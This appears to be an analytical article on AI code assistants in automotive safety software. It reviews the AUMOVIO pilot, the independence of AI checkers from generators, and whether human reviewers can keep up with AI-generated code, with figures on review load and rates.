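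The comparison may also have favoured the models if their prompts contained the rules, because the score would then partly measure how well they follow instructions, while the engineers wrote their code for a product and not for this checker. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* reports evidence of a similar effect in Python programs. When an analyser guided the models on one set of tasks, the share of programs that worked and raised no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security judgement confirmed a significant gain in only two. A team that sends `verify`'s findings back to the model should therefore not use a better `verify` score as its evidence that the code has improved.

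An earlier AWS blog post misled readers about the AUMOVIO scores. It presented them as "improvements in code quality and better adherence to standards" and swapped the labels of the best model's two C scores. In the post, an AUMOVIO manager said that the assistant "ensures we maintain automotive standards compliance". He also co-wrote the later study, which warns against interpreting the scores this way.

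### Nine developers over two weeks

In a two-week pilot, nine AUMOVIO developers used the assistant on their own production tasks and then filled in a survey.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Overall experience | 3.89 out of 5 on average |
| Would recommend it to colleagues | 4.00 out of 5 on average |
| Effect on productivity | 4.67 out of 7 on average |
| Frequency of use | Daily: 4; rarely: 4 |
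| Accuracy of its reasoning | Accurate: 5; neutral: 4 |
| Output conforms to the rules | Always: 1; most of the time: 5; sometimes: 2; never: 1 |
| Most-used tool, several answers allowed | `verify`: 4; `generate`: 3; `edit`: 3 |

Almost half the developers used the assistant every day and almost half hardly used it, a split the averages don't show. The productivity rating is only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. AWS has claimed that the platform the assistant belongs to makes software development more than 50% faster, but the pilot did not measure development time.

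Zinovyeva and colleagues present `verify` as the most-used tool and conclude that developers treat verification as a separate step. But `verify` led by only one answer, and the researchers themselves say that with nine respondents only large gaps are meaningful. Developers also reported running `verify` on existing human-written code, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

Six of the eight developers who answered the question preferred the prompt-only models to the fine-tuned ones. If developers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time. Speed may also explain the preference. The prompt-only option in the pilot included models that answered in 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned ones took about a minute and a half. The prompt-only model with the fewest C violations was the slowest of all, so a team that chooses an assistant for its speed may get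 code that needs more correction.

Only one developer said that the output always conformed to the rules, although the models' code had scored better than human C code in the automatic test. This caution is mildly reassuring, because the researchers list false confidence among the main dangers. People may trust code because it passes the pattern checks, even though it violates a functional or timing requirement. The researchers argue that this can happen but did not measure how often. Nobody knows whether a developer in the pilot accepted faulty code because `verify` had found nothing.

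The participants were volunteers from teams already due to try AI tools, so they may have viewed the tools more favourably than their colleagues did. All the answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not record how often anyone used each tool, which generated code the developers committed, or how much they changed it first. The answers therefore may not distinguish developers who rewrote the generated code from those who accepted it unread.

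The survey shows what developers want from a checking tool, but not whether approval before merging works. Developers valued being able to check code themselves and getting an answer quickly enough to keep reading and editing. According to AWS, when the assistant changes code, the editor asks the developer to confirm the change. That developer is the person who requested the code, but from ASIL B upwards somebody else should approve the merge. The study did not compare levels of human control or break its results down by ASIL, although the comment in its example carries an ASIL tag.

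### Why the checker needs different blind spots

Zinovyeva and colleagues keep the checker independent of the generator because two models from the same family may miss the same defect. A second check adds little if it shares the first one's faults, which is also why the two halves of a split ASIL requirement must be independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI code review.

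Using different models reduces the overlap but does not remove it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, coding agents from several vendors wrote the program in three languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an entrance test. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if their faults had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification.

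The researchers also had every possible group of three versions vote on the answer. Voting removed all observed failures in 68% of the groups. The remaining groups failed on an average of about 416 inputs, slightly more than the average of 387 for a single version. Diversity therefore helped most groups, but voting gave no protection where versions shared a fault.

There is less evidence on reviewing code than on writing it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a language model had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer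 rather than from combining two different models.

The organisational independence that safety standards require does not solve this problem. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same model. The I3 independence that ISO 26262 requires at ASIL D does not rule out a shared model either. An assessor from another department is independent of the developers' manager, but if she relies on their model for her analysis, its mistakes can affect her work as well as theirs.

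Using a checker without a language model is not enough either. AUMOVIO's pattern checkers do not read requirements, so they cannot misread them as a model can, but they also cannot find errors like the eight-frame counter. A checker meant to find such errors must get the requirement independently. If a comment cites the wrong requirement number, AUMOVIO's script puts the wrong text into the prompt, and a second model given the same prompt will find that the code matches that text.

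This will matter more if AUMOVIO extends the assistant to unit tests, which AWS said would come in the next release. The plan was to generate the tests from the same system designs as the code. Zinovyeva and colleagues write that test generation would need the same separation as checking. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that a second agent can inherit the first one's misunderstanding by reading its code, explanations or tests. For the persistence check, the test-writing agent should therefore receive the 0.3-second requirement and the frame rate but not the finished function.

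## Whether human reviewers can keep up with generated code

A person still has to approve the change at Level 2 and read it at Level 1, however independent the automatic checker is. Both levels fail if an AI writes code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked code review at a company whose developers doubled their output with AI.

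### Twice as many changes at one company

The company sells an online platform for customer support. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (GitHub's name for merge requests) per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer and month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
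| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

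For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. Human reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100. But the number without a human comment rose from 61 to 245, and the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Either the code had become much cleaner or reviewers were reading it less closely. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a careful reviewer may also approve code without comment after finding nothing to criticise.

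Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This figure measures elapsed time, not time spent reading. The AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more comments but no extra rounds of revision. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, not by reviewing faster.

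### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. The decline in reverts does not establish that reviewers were still catching the defects, because a revert happens only if a defect gets past review, somebody notices it, and the team undoes the change instead of correcting it. Very different situations can produce the same revert rate, as these invented figures for 1,000 changes show.

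| | Before | Cleaner code, weaker review | Same code, weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Caught in review | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Merged with a defect | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Reviewers catch 60% of the defective changes in the first case and 20% in the other two, yet the team reverts ten changes in all three cases. In the last case, 70 defects remain in the product instead of 30.

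He and colleagues interpret the flat rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and do not claim that review caught the defects. They warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents. Bug fixes also increased more than pull requests overall. At the usage level of April 2026, the researchers estimate 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

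A revert rate would be even less informative for car software. If a customer support page breaks, customers complain within hours. An emergency brake that counts eight frames instead of nine behaves differently only when a false prediction lasts exactly eight frames. A driver who feels the brakes can't tell that the count was wrong, so the team could go years without reverting the change.

### What reviewers report and what experiments measure

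Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and He and colleagues observed that reviewers became less strict as the load increased, although at a different company.

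The caution extends to work that Stepien puts at Level 1. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they were to accept, without asking for further explanation, changes that had passed the automatic checks. The gap between AI and human changes was widest for refactoring, where 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and only 21 were more willing. The true gap may be smaller because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

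No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted defects in AI-written code and measured what share of them human reviewers found. Two experiments come close. In one, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, with eight bugs planted across three of them. The researchers varied the labels giving the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated the same code lower when the label said its author was junior.

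The researchers measured ratings and numbers of comments, not the share of the eight bugs that reviewers found, and the only AI-written piece of code had no planted bugs. Some participants left no comment even on faulty code, so the researchers required at least one comment from later participants. Requiring a comment with each approval would give a supplier no better evidence of careful reading than requiring a click.

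In the other experiment, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Again, labelling the code as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The two experiments suggest that a Level 2 process cannot rely on labels alone to make reviewers more careful.

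Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, can also mislead people before they read the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a plausible but unmeasured chain of errors that starts when an AI links a change to the wrong issue. If the change's author accepts the link unchecked, other AI tools use it to write a misleading summary and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. In a car project, a wrong requirement tag could send a brake change to someone who only knows the seat heater.

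### Showing reviewers where to look

Reviewers don't have time to scrutinize every line of a change, but they miss faults if they trust all of it. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool that helps reviewers decide how far to trust each part of a change. In the first workshop, participants grouped the difficulties of reviewing AI-written changes and voted on which were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes.

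In the resulting design, the reviewer starts with an overview of the change, then moves to individual files and finally to small groups of related lines. The tool marks files and lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them. A second AI, called the judge, gives its verdict in traffic-light colours.

The risk marking would draw attention to a threshold in the brake code that nobody has touched for years. It would be less useful for a new function, which has no history, and the ASIL already gives a car project a better signal. The green light is more worrying because, if the judge makes the same mistake as the generator, it encourages the reviewer to hurry past the line with the eight. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's verdicts are AI output too and want the tool to present them as probabilities.

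The researchers then showed survey participants a video of a prototype. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because AI appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort and 67% expected it to help them judge whether a change was trustworthy. Nobody used the tool on real work, and they did not test whether it helps people find more defects.

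### Intervening before the code is finished

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, describe teams that no longer rely on the final review for all their control. They interviewed five practitioners chosen from 50 respondents to a survey of a Swiss university's computer science alumni. One software architect said that manually reviewing AI-generated work takes three to four times as long as generating it. An engineering manager said his team had to discard and rebuild a feature after AI-generated changes had piled up for months without enough review.

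The interviewees add control at two earlier points. Before generation, they write down conventions and design decisions that experienced colleagues used to keep in their heads. The architect estimated that two thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification. During generation, he watches the agent step by step and interrupts it when it goes in the wrong direction. Automatic checks then run on the result before anyone reviews it, and if reviewers keep finding the same problem, the team adds a check for it.

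For the persistence check, the specification could require nine consecutive frames, because at 25 frames a second the first and eighth frames are only 0.28 seconds apart. An engineer watching the agent could stop it if it wrote eight instead. If she missed the mistake, a test with exactly eight frames would fail. After the second such mistake, the team could require every function to call one verified conversion routine instead of using hand-written conversions.

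Even when an engineer intervenes early, someone else still has to approve the code. An engineer who has steered the agent for an hour is close to being the code's author, so she no longer counts as an independent approver. She also can't do other work while she watches the agent, which uses up some of the time the AI saves.

These practices may not be common. Only 13 of the 50 survey respondents used files that give an AI standing instructions, while 23 wanted help with review standards for AI-written code. Five interviews cannot show that the new arrangement catches more defects, and one interviewee co-wrote the paper.

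### What may not carry over to car software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary software. The customer support company had no limit on AI spending and many new code repositories, so He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound. AI use was associated with a 44% gain in newer repositories, but in those created before 2022 the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant. Suppliers that mostly maintain old C code may therefore face a smaller increase in changes.

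A car supplier also has less freedom to skip human review. ISO 26262 highly recommends inspections from ASIL B upwards, so a supplier that let a third of such changes through without inspection would have to justify its choice of other methods. If it inspected them all, its review queue might grow. The recommendation would not prevent silent approvals, because a tired reviewer can tick off a checklist as easily as she can approve a pull request.

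The finding about complex code is more likely to apply to car software, since a C function with many conditions also makes a reviewer keep track of a lot at once. Nobody has tested this with automotive engineers. AUMOVIO's pilot involved them but collected only their opinions.

### How many lines six hours will cover

In *HITL Integration Protocol*, Stepien allows 90 minutes to review 100 lines of AI-generated ASIL B code and 30 minutes for 100 lines written by hand. He gives no source for either figure. At these rates, a reviewer with six hours a week can cover 400 lines of AI-generated code or 1,200 lines of handwritten code.

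In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including 24 at the telecoms supplier Ericsson. The median developer spent about three hours a week reviewing code, and only about a quarter spent more than six. In three hours, a reviewer covers 200 lines of AI-written code.

A second table in the same chapter contradicts Stepien's 90-minute figure. It allows 30 minutes for 50 to 100 lines of a standard algorithm, which is 30 to 60 minutes per 100 lines, and two hours for 100 to 200 lines of brake control, which is 60 to 120 minutes per 100 lines.

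Published inspection rates give some support to Stepien's lower figure of 30 minutes per 100 lines, or 200 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for individual reviews, at which developers found more than half of the defects in their code. Stepien's figure is therefore at the upper limit of the effective range. His figure for AI-written code, about 67 lines an hour, is cautious, but no experiment shows that AI-written code needs three times as long.

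He also says, again without a source, that reviewers approve 85% of AI-generated code on the first review. An approval rate alone does not show whether the approvals were justified.

The extra time clearly increased output at the customer support company, where each developer changed an average of 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026.

| Lines changed per developer and month | Minutes per 100 lines | Review hours per month | Review hours per week |
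|---|---|---|---|
| 5,246 | 30 | 26 | 6 |
| 12,505 | 30 | 63 | 14 |
| 12,505 | 90 | 188 | 43 |

At Stepien's rate for AI-written code, each developer would need a full-time reviewer. The line counts probably include tests and configuration that a reviewer can read faster, so the real load would be lower.

The amount of review is very different for a small car project such as Stepien's cruise control, which has 25,000 lines of code and took 17.5 months. If an AI wrote 70% of the code, reviewing every line once would take about 300 hours, or four hours a week for the whole team. If the team rewrote each line five times on average, review would take 20 hours a week. Level 2 is therefore practical for a project of this size as long as the AI doesn't keep rewriting code that people have already reviewed.

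### Remedies and their costs

Stepien recommends keeping changes below 100 lines. The experiment by Singh and colleagues supports simpler changes, so it supports this advice if smaller changes are also simpler. Respondents to Gullstrand Heander's survey rated the small groups of lines higher than the rest of the design. But splitting 400 lines into four changes still leaves 400 lines to review. It also adds three approvals and can hide a mistake that is visible only when the parts are side by side. For example, if one change sets the frame rate and another sets the frame count, a reviewer who sees only one cannot tell whether a value of eight is wrong.

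Running automatic checks before human review saves reading time. In Stepien's 90-minute checklist, coding rules, code quality and traceability take up 25 minutes. If tools did all of that work, six hours of review would cover about 550 lines instead of 400. But someone has to write and maintain the checks, and passing results may encourage automation bias.

AI reviewers are less predictable than fixed checks. In the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a model found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong loop boundary, every time. For bugs that required knowledge of the application, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. In one function, the model flagged something harmless in all five runs and marked the faulty calculation as correct. An AI review of ASIL code should therefore be able to send a change back, but it should not replace human approval the way it partly did at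 the customer support company.

Rotating reviewers spreads the work and prevents the same two colleagues from always approving each other's code. No one seems to have measured its effect on reviews of AI-written code, but He et al. found that a few people reviewed far more than everyone else, so there may be room to share the work. Rotation is hardest at ASIL C and D, where a company that follows Stepien's rule can rotate only among engineers qualified in functional safety, and each of them needs time to learn an unfamiliar component.

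A team can also reserve the slow review for code with an ASIL. Suppose an AI writes 1,200 lines a week, of which 300 are ASIL-rated. Reviewing everything at 90 minutes per 100 lines takes 18 hours. If the team spends 30 minutes per 100 lines on the QM code, the total falls to nine hours, which is still more than one reviewer's six. Dropping the QM review would take the team below Level 1. QM code that could disturb the brake also needs the slow review, which reduces the saving. Stolze and Strässle's architect also distinguishes by risk. He would accept a short-lived prototype that nobody understands line by line, but not a database migration.

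Of these remedies, only planting defects measures what reviewers catch. A team inserts known faults into changes on a separate branch, sends the changes through normal review and counts how many faults the reviewers find. If they find 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Reviewing twenty changes of 50 lines each takes 15 hours at Stepien's rate. The pipeline must also keep these changes out of the product, even if a reviewer approves them.

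The planted faults should resemble the ones that matter, such as a missing timeout or a wrong frame count. A test made up of textbook bugs could inflate reviewers' scores, as it did for the AI reviewers. Reviewers will probably read more carefully than usual if they know a test is under way, so the team should spread the faults over several months and not announce which weeks contain them.
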